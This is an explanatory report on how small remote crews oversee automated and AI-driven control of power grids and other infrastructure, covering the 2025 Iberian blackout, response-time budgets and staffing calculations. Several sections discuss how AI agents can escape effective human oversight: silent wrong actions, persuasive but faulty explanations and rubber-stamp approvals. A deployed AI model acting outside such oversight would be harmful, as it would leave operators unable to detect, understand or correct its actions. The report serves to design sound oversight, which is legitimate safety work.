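# Overseeing Autonomous Control of Critical Infrastructure with Small Remote Crews

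## What a small remote crew is asked to oversee

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. The person plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses faults, intervenes if necessary, and learns from what happened. Aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have run this way for decades. Power grids, satellite fleets and offshore oil and gas platforms now do too, and the people in charge are often far from the equipment.

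A unit is one supervised thing, such as a substation, a platform or a satellite. A small crew has too few people to watch every unit continuously, so it relies on the system to alert it when a unit needs attention. This is awkward because most of what the crew knows about a unit comes through the same automation it is there to check.

### An ordinary hour in a grid control room

NESO, the National Energy System Operator, balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain. Dimple Shastri, an engineer in its control room, described the job during the 2020 pandemic in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*. Two of the four people on her team sent instructions to power stations, one covering the north and the other the south. They relied largely on the grid's frequency, which stays at 50 hertz when generation matches demand, falls when there is too little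 generation, and rises when there is too much.

Other people narrow the problem before each hour begins. Forecasters refine their estimate of demand up to a day ahead, a strategy team plans from 24 hours down to four, and the balancing team takes over for the last four hours, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* Twice an hour, generators and other market participants submit new prices for raising or lowering their output, and the engineers take the cheapest offers that meet the need for the next thirty minutes, according to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* The engineers cannot see the small generators on local networks, so the forecasters have to estimate their output.

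Between rounds, the engineers tell stations to raise or lower their output, and keep flows within limits on lines where faults or maintenance have reduced the spare capacity. They also put some stations on "frequency response", a mode in which a station automatically adjusts its output as the frequency changes. This is supervisory control in its simplest form, because the engineers choose which machines will correct the frequency but don't make the corrections themselves.

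Some of the hour's work follows a fixed drill. If the frequency climbs to 50.15 hertz, the north and south engineers each take 150 megawatts off the system, simultaneously and independently. If the frequency is still too high, each takes off another 150. If a large generator fails, the frequency drops and the control room calls on reserve.

An operator's work in a given hour also depends on what the previous shift passed on. *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes a twelve-hour shift that starts with a briefing on the current state of the system and the outlook for the next twelve hours, and ends with the same briefing for the next team.

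### Three layers of control

Nearly all the corrections in that hour happen without the engineers. Control can be divided into three layers, which differ in speed and in how much a person can contribute.

Protection consists of fixed automatic devices that disconnect or shut down equipment within milliseconds to seconds when a limit is crossed. An under-frequency relay, for example, cuts off a predefined block of customers within seconds or less of the frequency falling to a set value. People choose the limits beforehand and deal with the consequences afterwards, but they have no part in the event itself. When a grid collapses in seconds, as the Spanish and Portuguese grids did in April 2025, no crew of any size can intervene by hand.

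Automatic control works mainly over seconds to minutes. Its fastest parts are the governors on generators, which continuously adjust output to steady the frequency. They respond as quickly as some protective relays, which disconnect equipment. Governors stop a fall in frequency but don't bring it back to normal. Restoring it takes roughly one to ten minutes, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid. Software called automatic generation control does most of this, and the dispatcher makes manual adjustments.

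The software works from a quantity called area control error, which it recalculates at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock drift, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much the area must help correct drift in the shared frequency. In NERC's example, an area is importing 310 megawatts instead of the scheduled 300, the frequency is 60.01 hertz instead of the scheduled 60, and B is −50. The error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 megawatts, which means the area is 5 megawatts short of its obligation. Anyone with the readings can repeat the calculation.

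Human decisions take minutes to hours. Operators bring reserves into place, reroute power by switching lines, plan outages, and handle failures that the automation could not clear, much of it by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the French transmission grid operator RTE, describes how operators think up possible actions, mostly from experience, and try them in a simulator before choosing. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so an operator may have to decide to start one long before the problem occurs.

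The layers also affect one another. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and if no one reduces its load in time, protection equipment disconnects it. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, leaving the operator with a harder problem and less time to solve it.

### What a learned model changes

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading the state of the system, reasoning about it, acting through software tools, and reading the result. Engineers are proposing to use both for the work of human operators, which requires judgement and which older automation never handled.

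So far, grid operators have used machine learning mostly for information. CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 summary from the international association of grid engineers, highlights five applications: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Only congestion management comes close to operating the grid. But the trend toward operation is clear enough, and three things change when such software takes over an operator's work.

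With a learned model, engineers no longer have a fixed rule to check, as they do when they test a relay at its limit or recompute an area control error. Tests on the model cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Agents add to the difficulty because they can compose new sequences of actions and change tactics while running, as Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. Small errors can build up from step to step, and some steps may be irreversible.

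The errors are also plausible, because a bad recommendation looks much like a good one and may come with a fluent explanation. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from those that give testable evidence of why the system behaved as it did. An operator with four minutes to spare will struggle to tell which kind is on the screen. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could cause a failure to spread if an operator trusts the AI's advice during an emergency and skips a manual step that a congested line needed.

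Even afterwards, it may be hard to establish what happened. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. Walton (2026) reported in September, in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, that the state's regulators had audited utilities' use of AI and saw new risks to critical infrastructure in it.

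The software also often determines when a person hears about anything. The British engineers act at 50.15 hertz, regardless of any model's output. By contrast, *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a future control room where software tracks the grid against an expected course. While the grid stays on that course, operators plan ahead and need not worry about real time. When the grid deviates, the software prompts them to revise the plan and suggests solutions.

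For people with too many screens this is a sensible design. The trouble is that if the software has the wrong picture of the grid, it may act wrongly and also see no reason to call anyone. One fault then produces both the problem and the silence. (A plain under-frequency relay does not share that fault, which is a good reason to leave protection out of the learned model's hands.)

### How much authority the AI has

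Rail operators grade automation in five steps, from manual driving with no automatic protection to trains with no staff aboard. For oversight, it is more useful to have a coarser division based on what happens if the operator does nothing.

An advisory AI only ranks options or warns of a risk, and the operator carries out whatever action she chooses.

An AI that acts after approval does nothing until a person confirms, but a single confirmation sets the equipment moving. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes software that proposes grid actions in under three seconds and shows their likely effects. The operator confirms one, and the system applies it. The three seconds don't include the time a person needs to judge the proposal, which usually determines whether the approval is a meaningful check.

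When an AI acts unless stopped, a crew can veto an action only if there is a gap between announcement and execution, and someone is free to intervene. Mussi and colleagues describe railway software that detects a conflict between trains, picks a new schedule and implements it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings. At the far end of their scale for air traffic, people can only revise a decision after it has taken effect, so they have no chance to veto it.

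Doing nothing isn't automatically the safe outcome. While an approval request sits unanswered, an overloaded line goes on heating.

In practice, approval can involve little review of individual actions. NESO's newer balancing platform lets engineers choose from a pre-selected, optimised list and send hundreds of instructions with one button press, according to NESO's *The start of the balancing mechanism revolution*. Nobody reads hundreds of instructions before pressing a button, so the engineer is approving the optimiser's method. In their 2022 paper, Marot and colleagues accept that operator confirmation might be dropped entirely where the response must be fast and the process keeps producing the expected result. Both conditions are reasonable, but a good record comes mostly from ordinary days, and the fast response may be needed in an emergency unlike any of them.

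### Why crews shrink

Crews are kept small and remote partly to save money. Staffing a desk day and night takes several salaries, and housing an operator on an offshore platform costs far more than seating one ashore. Operators are also scarce. In the 2020 paper, Marot and colleagues note that a trained operator can need months to learn a different system.

The number of units is growing as well, because grids that once had a few large power stations now have many wind farms, solar parks and batteries. Marot and colleagues expect the data that operators must consider to grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and conclude that supervising everything on dozens of screens cannot scale. In the British control room, a software change cut the time to instruct a battery or small unit from 30 seconds to 10 and raised the number of instructions engineers could issue from 100 a day to 300, according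 to *Balancing Mechanism System Updates* from National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor. At full use, the task takes engineers fifty minutes a day both before and after the change.

There is a serious case that having fewer people can be safer. A fire on an empty platform injures nobody, and no crew has to fly there in bad weather. ABB Review (2007) credits automation with relieving operators of hazardous, tedious and repetitive work. ABB sells automation, but the point about hazardous work is hard to dispute. People on site also make mistakes. Each planned outage on a grid brings in more workers and more communication between them, which Marot and colleagues say raises the risk of human error. They add that logging and reporting by hand take up an operator's attention without improving her understanding of the grid. Machines are also better at anything that must happen within a second.

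All of this supports moving people out of danger and giving dull or very fast work to machines, but it does not settle how many operators should remain. Moving ten operators from a platform to an office ashore removes the danger to them, but cutting the ten to two needs a separate justification. The two who remain will have long quiet stretches, broken by problems the automation could not solve. Marot and colleagues conclude from older research on automation that such operators should be more skilled than their predecessors and have lighter workloads. Plans to save money on staff tend to push toward lower skill and heavier workloads.

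### Three questions about any crew

Regulations increasingly demand human oversight of AI. Mussi and colleagues observe that how far such oversight is feasible remains an open question. For a particular crew and a particular failure, though, one can get a fairly definite answer by asking:

1. Does the operator learn of the problem in time?
2. Does the operator understand it?
3. Does the operator have a working means to act?

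The British procedure for high grid frequency meets all the criteria. Operators can see the frequency throughout the shift, a reading of 50.15 hertz has only one meaning, and the response is to tell power stations that take instructions to cut their output by a set number of megawatts.

Suppose an AI agent has spent the night rerouting power around a line it has wrongly classified as out of service. It raises no alarm because it detects no problem. The operator finds out only when protection trips an overloaded line elsewhere. She then has to work out why the network is in a configuration that no colleague chose. Experienced operators usually save time by recognizing a familiar pattern and going straight to a remedy, but this pattern is unfamiliar, so she has to reason it through from the beginning. If she works it out, she still needs a manual override, meaning the ability to stop or replace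 the automation's action. Her command has to reach the equipment without passing through the faulty agent or a failed link.

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the oversight fails. What happens then depends on the equipment. Many units have a safe state that they can reach and hold without human help. For example, a platform can shut in its wells, and a satellite can drop into safe mode and wait for instructions. A national grid has no comparable safe state, because switching it off is itself the accident to be avoided.

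## Listing the crew's tasks and the time each allows

Anyone judging a proposed crew needs a list of every intervention the plan requires of it. Planners often write only that operators will "intervene if necessary", which nobody can test because it specifies no action or deadline.

Most entries in the task list come from operating procedures, the alarm list, the conditions under which the automation hands over control, and past incidents, including those at other companies. Each entry should give the problem, the first sign of it that reaches the crew, the operator's response, the latest time at which that response still helps, and its side effects, which mattered a great deal in Spain's 2025 blackout.

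Lists of crew tasks tend to omit stopping automation that is running smoothly toward the wrong result, because no procedure includes it. They also tend to omit responses to the automation, such as vetoing an action that an AI has announced. The time allowed for a veto is the time between the announcement and the action.

### The test for each task

A person can do a task only if:

detect + diagnose + decide + act + communication delay < time budget

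The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still help. Within that time, an operator has to notice the sign, work out what is wrong, and act. The time for acting includes the equipment's response time and any drive to the site. Communication delay counts in both directions, because the measurement has to reach the control room and the command has to travel back.

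Suppose an overloaded line will trip in ten minutes. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice the alarm, three minutes to find the cause, two minutes to choose a remedy and one minute to instruct a power station, which needs two more minutes to reduce its output. Communication adds ten seconds. The total is 8 minutes 40 seconds, which is within the time allowed. If the alarm is among forty others and she takes two minutes to notice it, the total is 10 minutes 10 seconds and the line trips.

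These numbers are invented, but they show why the planner should not enter averages. A crew that meets the deadline on average may miss it nearly half the time. The planner should enter the times of a slow but competent operator at a bad hour, and the shortest time the fault could plausibly allow. Some of the operator times can come from takeover experiments, and the rest should come from the crew's own drills.

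The test also assumes that the operator is free when the trouble starts. It can show that a task is impossible for a person, but not that the crew is large enough.

### Typical time budgets

The time operators have to respond to the same kind of trouble can differ widely. In the blackout of western North America on 10 August 1996, power swung back and forth between north and south. The swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 megawatts to 1,600 in roughly seventy seconds, according to Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*. At that rate they doubled about every twelve seconds, so an operator who noticed them at 100 megawatts had about 47 seconds before they reached 1,600. Spanish operators who faced similar swings in 2025 had several minutes.

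The voltage and frequency figures in the table come from the Iberian blackout. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that investigators concluded manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. According to the timeline in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the frequency collapse lasted five seconds, from the loss of synchronism to the loss of the last link.

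| Trouble | Time budget | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency collapse | At most 5 seconds | Iberia, 2025: Power Magazine |
| Fast voltage rise | About 38 seconds | Iberia, 2025: Alalem Albustami and Taha |
| Growing power swings | About 70 seconds | Western North America, 1996: Venkatasubramanian and colleagues |
| Line overload | Usually minutes | The line's short-time rating, for the actual load and weather |
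| Well shut-in | Usually seconds to a few minutes | The platform's shutdown design and measured valve closing times |
| Satellite collision warning | Usually hours to days | The predicted time of closest approach, less the time to plan and send a manoeuvre |

The last three rows give only an order of magnitude, because the actual time depends on the particular line, well or orbit. A planner who cannot get that figure from the equipment's owner has no basis for assigning the task to anyone.

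### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny day. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout and published its final report in March 2026. It was Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

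Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. A surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it. A shunt reactor is a large coil connected between the network and earth. It absorbs reactive power, so connecting one lowers the voltage and disconnecting one raises it.

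The trouble began with two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. In the first, from 12:03 to 12:08, it swung about once every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced this to the electronic converters that connect generators to the grid in part of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, power swung between Iberia and eastern Europe about once every five seconds.

The operators dealt with both episodes by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain (eleven by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' count, ten by Bialek's), following a protocol that the French and Spanish grid operators share. Damping, a measure of how fast swings die out, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and 4% in the second. At 6%, each swing is about a third smaller than the one before. These tasks suited people because the operators had minutes to act, a visible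 symptom and a procedure ready.

The steps taken to damp the swings also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power exported, each line carried less and so produced more reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. None of this broke a limit, and by 12:32 the swings had died away and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network.

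Over the next minute and a half the system collapsed:

| Time | Seconds since 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | 0–48 | Voltage starts to climb. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, removing another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
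| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 77–78 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and its frequency drops |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

The order of the trips is less certain than the table suggests. Some plant owners had no fault records, and not all clocks were accurate enough to put events within the same second in sequence, according to the passages that WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes. The mechanism is on firmer ground. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced, whatever the voltage.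 The change in absorption follows from the change in output:

change in reactive power = change in real power × tan(arccos(power factor))

Alalem Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a power factor of 0.98, plants absorb about 0.203 megavars for each megawatt they generate, so a drop of 500 megawatts removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 megavars. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, and their protection disconnected them too.

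When the frequency then fell, automatic load shedding cut off customers as designed. Those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators tripped.

### Why nobody connected the remaining reactors

At 12:32 Spain had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand, and the panel found that they could not do so in time. The connected share was probably lower in the south, where the cascade began. Alalem Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, write that connected reactors were absorbing 1.3 gigavars while 2.7 gigavars of reactors were out of service. This comparison assumes that both figures describe the south.

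By this inequality, the task was far from feasible, and a quicker operator wouldn't have changed the result much. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) assumes that a hand-switched reactor takes 30 seconds to respond, including detection, communication and switching. With 38 seconds available in total, the operator has eight seconds to work out what is happening and choose which reactors to connect.

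Detection may have been the harder part. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, and measured voltage reached 435.4 at 12:33:16, according to *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026). An alarm set at that limit would have sounded three seconds before Iberia began to fall out of step. At Granada, it would not have sounded before the first trip, because the 400-kilovolt side of the transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the limit. The protection there measured the 220-kilovolt side, where the voltage was higher relative to its normal value.

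The crew also lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, as pv magazine reported. Several conventional power stations were falling short of their required contribution, but the grid operator checked this only afterwards. The detection time in the inequality was therefore longer than the emergency.

### Automatic switching and its settings

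The panel recommended replacing manual switching of shunt reactors with automatic control, according to Power Magazine. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a softer recommendation, that grid operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. *Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (2026) notes that many reactors and capacitors now switch automatically at extreme voltages, but that the Spanish grid lacked such automatic switching.

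An automatic scheme that switched reactors as the voltage began to climb would have had most of a minute to act before the Granada trip, but only about three seconds after the Badajoz trips. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that reactors are static devices and cannot make up for generators that fail to control voltage continuously. The company had an interest in saying so, and Spain's competition regulator opened a case against it in April 2026. But the panel also thought that in the final 38 seconds only continuous control by generators, converters and similar equipment could have limited the voltage. Automatic reactors would probably have added time and margin earlier on, which is a good reason to install them, but would not have been enough by themselves in the last seconds.

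The cascade was also automatic; no operator disconnected the plants at Granada or Badajoz. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or suit the system's needs. Some plants tripped at voltages they should have tolerated, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

The grid still needed its protection, since excessive voltage can destroy equipment. Alalem Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a synthetic network of 2,000 nodes, and their results suggest that the problem was how the plants behaved. In the main simulation, the first plant tripped after 15 seconds and the affected area broke away about four seconds later. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them tripped. When the plants had no overvoltage relays, the area still broke away after 84 seconds, though it survived as an island.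 The network isn't a model of Spain, and they tuned it to be fragile, so the comparison between the runs is more informative than the timings, which don't carry over.

Manual control was too slow, and automatic control was fast enough to bring down two countries' grids, so the numbers people choose in advance deserve a closer look. In Spain, for example, the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, while the grid could run as high as 435. The gap was five kilovolts at most, and some plants had none. In the fastest phase the voltage rose by about 0.9 kilovolts per second, enough to cross five kilovolts in less than six seconds. The panel wants Spain to keep to the usual European ceiling of 420 kilovolts, which would allow 17 to 22 seconds at the same rate. That is still too short for switching by hand but ample for an automatic device,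 provided that the plants' relays don't disconnect them below 435 kilovolts.

### Who should have each task

The planner can use these numbers to assign tasks. A person can do a task if a slow but competent operator would finish it within the shortest plausible time available. Otherwise, an automatic device must do it, and the planner should apply the same test to the device. If the device is also too slow, only a measure taken before the event will help, such as a larger reserve, a wider margin or a decision not to switch a line that day.

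Alalem Albustami and colleagues run the machine version of this test for overvoltage relays, which trip only if the voltage stays too high for a set delay. The fastest devices they consider start to respond after 20 milliseconds, and renewable plants after 100. On a standard test network, the loss of a large customer immediately pushed the voltage at one plant above its relay's threshold. With a relay delay of 160 milliseconds and no response, that plant tripped and nine more followed. When the network's renewable plants were set to absorb a total of 48 extra megavars, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped, and no plants were lost. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, one relay remained unprotected in the set of events they tested, even with all 300 megavars of the fastest devices.

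In other words, the relay delay decided whether any rescue was possible, and somebody chose that delay long before the event. (The result is sensitive to detail. If a relay resets only once the voltage has fallen 2% below its threshold, the reserve it needs can change as much as it does with a different delay.)

Where the budget is shorter than human response, then, people can oversee only the settings, limits and tests made beforehand. An entry in the task list that reads "operator monitors protection" should become a set of checks with a name and a date beside each:

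- The device measures the quantity at the right place. At Granada, the grid's operators and the relay were looking at different sides of a transformer.
- The threshold and delay match the rules, and also match the settings of neighbouring equipment.
- Someone has worked out what the device's action does to everything else. Load shedding passed its own test and still raised the voltage.
- Engineers investigate every unexplained trip on ordinary days. The panel recommended this as a way to find bad settings before they add up.

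A crew also cannot approve each action of a learned model that controls voltage or power flow within seconds, so the crew has to set fixed limits on those actions, such as how much equipment the model may switch at once. A separate device should enforce those limits, for the same reason that the model should not control protection.

Better forecasting can give operators minutes instead of seconds for some tasks. Alalem Albustami and Taha built a screening tool that checks which single events would start a cascade from the grid's present state. On four test networks it examined 185 events and caught all 55 dangerous ones, with five false alarms. A full check of the 2,000-node network took 220 seconds. It showed, before the voltage rise, that the drop in renewable output would be dangerous, as would 45 of 73 other events. With that result, an operator can reconnect reactors or postpone a switching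 action while the grid is still calm, instead of trying to act faster than a relay. But the tool needs accurate data from inside the plants. When the relay thresholds were uncertain by 1% of normal voltage, it could declare almost no event safe on three of the test networks, and Spanish operators had far less precise information than that about many of their plants.

Oversight in advance can also fail when the overseers lack authority. The Spanish grid operator had already recognised that renewable plants should control voltage, and was waiting for regulators to approve the change when the blackout happened, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research centre. The relays belonged to many companies. A crew responsible for events lasting seconds therefore needs the right to see other owners' settings, and someone in the organisation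 needs the power to get them changed.

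## Calculating how many operators are needed

The time test for each task assumes that an operator is free when trouble starts. Whether anyone will be free depends on how many units the crew oversees, how often each needs help, how long the help takes, and whether several need help at once.

A hypothetical crew supervises 100 units around the clock. Each unit needs help once every eight hours, and each call occupies one operator for four minutes. A fan-out calculation gives one operator for the 100 units, queueing gives two, and a surge calculation gives fourteen. The results differ because the methods use different assumptions about when the calls arrive.

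### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many units one operator can handle. Robotics researchers devised it for people in charge of several ground robots. Calculating it requires two measurements: neglect time, which is how long a unit performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long an operator takes to restore the unit to that level.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

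In the example, each unit runs for 476 minutes and then needs four minutes of help, so the fan-out is 476/4 + 1 = 120. One operator seems to be enough for 100 units, with room for 20 more.

At four minutes each, 120 units take 480 minutes, which is the whole eight hours. Fan-out is therefore the number of units that keeps an operator busy every minute, and one operator can handle that many without delay only if each call arrives just as the previous one ends. Real calls overlap, so some substations have to wait.

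This is the objection that Cummings and Mitchell (2008) raise in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people in charge of several drones. They add the missing time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A unit may wait either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

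Cummings and Mitchell measured both in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that called for a change of plan, and the other had 13. Three people worked from a table of times, three from a graphical timeline, and three from a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended schedule changes. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

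Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed trouble made up 63% of all waiting time in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula for the busier session, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, with a 36% drop even for the software that acted by itself. Operators who received recommendations struggled because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

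With only three people per display, the exact percentages are not very reliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other work. The direction of the effect is more certain, because any waiting time lowers the fan-out estimate. If calls in the example went unnoticed for an average of four minutes, fan-out would drop from 120 to about 60, and one operator would no longer be enough. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

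Fan-out also assumes that all units are alike. Nneji (2019), in *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations*, a thesis on railway and airline dispatchers, describes a variant for mixed fleets. It accepts a fleet only if each unit can run unattended for as long as the operator needs to help all the others. The 100 identical units pass, since the other 99 take 396 minutes and each unit can run for 476. A single old substation that needs attention every hour would fail. (The rule is too strict, because an operator need not visit units in turn and could look at the old substation more often. It does show why the planner should not hide one demanding unit in an average.)

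### Waiting for a free operator

Queueing theory gives the waiting time from the rate of calls and the time each one takes. The simplest version assumes that calls arrive randomly and independently, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most calls are short and a few are very long. Here the average handling time is four minutes.

The 100 units produce 100 calls in 480 minutes, or 0.208 a minute. One operator can finish 0.25 a minute. Her utilisation, the share of the shift she spends busy with tasks, is the first number divided by the second:

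utilisation = 0.208 / 0.25 = 83%

The average number of calls in her hands, counting the one she is working on, follows from that:

calls in hand = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) = 0.833 / 0.167 = 5

A new call has to wait for those five, at an average of four minutes each, so the mean wait is 20 minutes. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study of remote pilots by Saephan and Sadler, gives the same result as a formula. The mean wait is λ / (μ(μ − λ)), where λ is the arrival rate and μ is the rate at which the operator finishes calls.

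The operator in this example is free for 80 minutes of her shift, but the average call still waits 20 minutes. Her free time comes when nobody is calling, and she can't save it for later.

For two or more operators, call centres use the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024) sets out in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. It gives the probability that a call finds everyone busy. The workload A is the arrival rate divided by one operator's finishing rate, here 0.833. For two operators:

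X = (A² / 2) × 2 / (2 − A) = 0.595

probability of waiting = X / (1 + A + X) = 0.595 / 2.429 = 0.245

Dividing that probability by the crew's spare finishing rate gives the mean wait over all calls, including those that don't wait at all:

mean wait = 0.245 / (2 × 0.25 − 0.208) = 0.84 minutes

The second operator halves the utilisation and cuts the wait by a factor of 24.

| Operators on duty | Utilisation | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 10 minutes |
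|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 20 minutes | 55% |
| 2 | 42% | 50 seconds | 1.3% |
| 3 | 28% | 6 seconds | 0.03% |

These numbers depend on the assumptions, especially in the first row. If every call took exactly four minutes, the mean wait with one operator would be ten minutes instead of 20. The formula also ignores that a unit already waiting can't call again, and allowing for that reduces the 20 minutes to about 14. Even with these corrections, one operator is too few, and for two operators the corrections are too small to matter.

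The last column is more useful to a planner than the mean. At 100 calls a shift, 1.3% means that roughly one call per shift waits more than ten minutes with two operators on duty. The time test for each task also has to include the wait, in addition to the time to diagnose and decide. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the operator finished with 80 seconds to spare. With two operators on duty, one call in six waits longer than that, and if the overload is one of those calls, the line trips. A third operator reduces the share to about 3%. Letting urgent calls interrupt routine ones is a cheaper remedy, but it only works if the alarm shows which calls are urgent.

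In Saephan and Sadler's model of a single pilot, tripling the number of aircraft made radio calls wait about nine times as long. The model used timings from 1,075 calls that pilots had made in a simulator while managing four or twelve air taxis. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited six seconds. Those figures rose to 55% and 17 seconds with eight aircraft, and to 80% and 56 seconds with twelve. In one of the twelve-aircraft runs, the pilot went eleven and a half minutes without a pause. The model assumed the pilot could move instantly from one call to the next, so real waits would be longer.

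### How busy an operator should be

Planners often try to keep each operator's utilisation between 40% and 70%. By that rule, one operator for the 100 units would be overloaded, two would be just inside the range, and three would have too little to do.

The upper limit has the better support. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly above 70% utilisation, and Nneji reports the same pattern. Saephan and Sadler trace the limit to a 1980 book on models of human-machine interaction and a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers, in which delays rose steeply at around 65 to 75% utilisation. This rise is partly a property of queues and would occur even if the operator were a machine that never tired. For a single operator, the mean wait is 0.7 handling times at 42% utilisation, 2.3 at 70%, 5 at 83% and 9 at 90%. Some of the evidence for the limit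 therefore concerns queueing delays and some concerns fatigue, and the two need not imply the same limit for every job.

The evidence for the lower limit is weaker. Saephan and Sadler take their figure of 40% from a 2007 experiment in which people supervised simulated missiles, while Nneji puts it at 30% and attributes that only to some of the research. Boredom is a real danger for operators with little to do, but the threshold at which it begins is a guess.

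Even the range as a whole may not apply to critical infrastructure, since nobody in these studies was running a power grid or an offshore platform. Saephan and Sadler say it is unclear whether the range holds for remote pilots who share a fleet, and they suspect that the best range depends heavily on the application. For infrastructure, 70% is a sensible ceiling to plan with, but a planner should not refuse a third operator because the calculation puts her at 28%. She can do other work, as long as she can drop it at once.

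Keeping utilisation below 70% does not guarantee that units get help in time. In the example, a single operator with 84 units would be exactly 70% busy, but the average call would wait more than nine minutes. The plan therefore has to meet both the utilisation limit, which protects the operator, and the time budget, which protects the equipment.

The planner also has to count work other than calls from units, including planned switching, telephone calls, logs and the handover briefing. If those tasks take 30% of each operator's time, the two-operator crew is busy 72% of the time, not 42%.

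When the work is too varied for formulas, simulation is the better tool. Nneji built a simulator of a dispatch centre and checked it against data from freight railways, commuter railways and an airline. Of the fleet and control-room features she varied, fleet size had by far the clearest effect on the dispatchers' workload, while the shift schedule had one of the smallest effects.

Average utilisation over a shift also doesn't show whether calls were bunched together. In Saephan and Sadler's simulations, some of the runs with the lowest utilisation had the longest queues, because the calls came in clusters with gaps between them.

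### When many units call at once

A surge occurs when many units need help at once because of a shared cause, such as a storm, a failed communication link or a faulty software update. If 40 of the 100 units call at the same moment, two operators who spend four minutes on each call will handle them in 20 rounds of two calls. The last two units wait 19 rounds, or 76 minutes.

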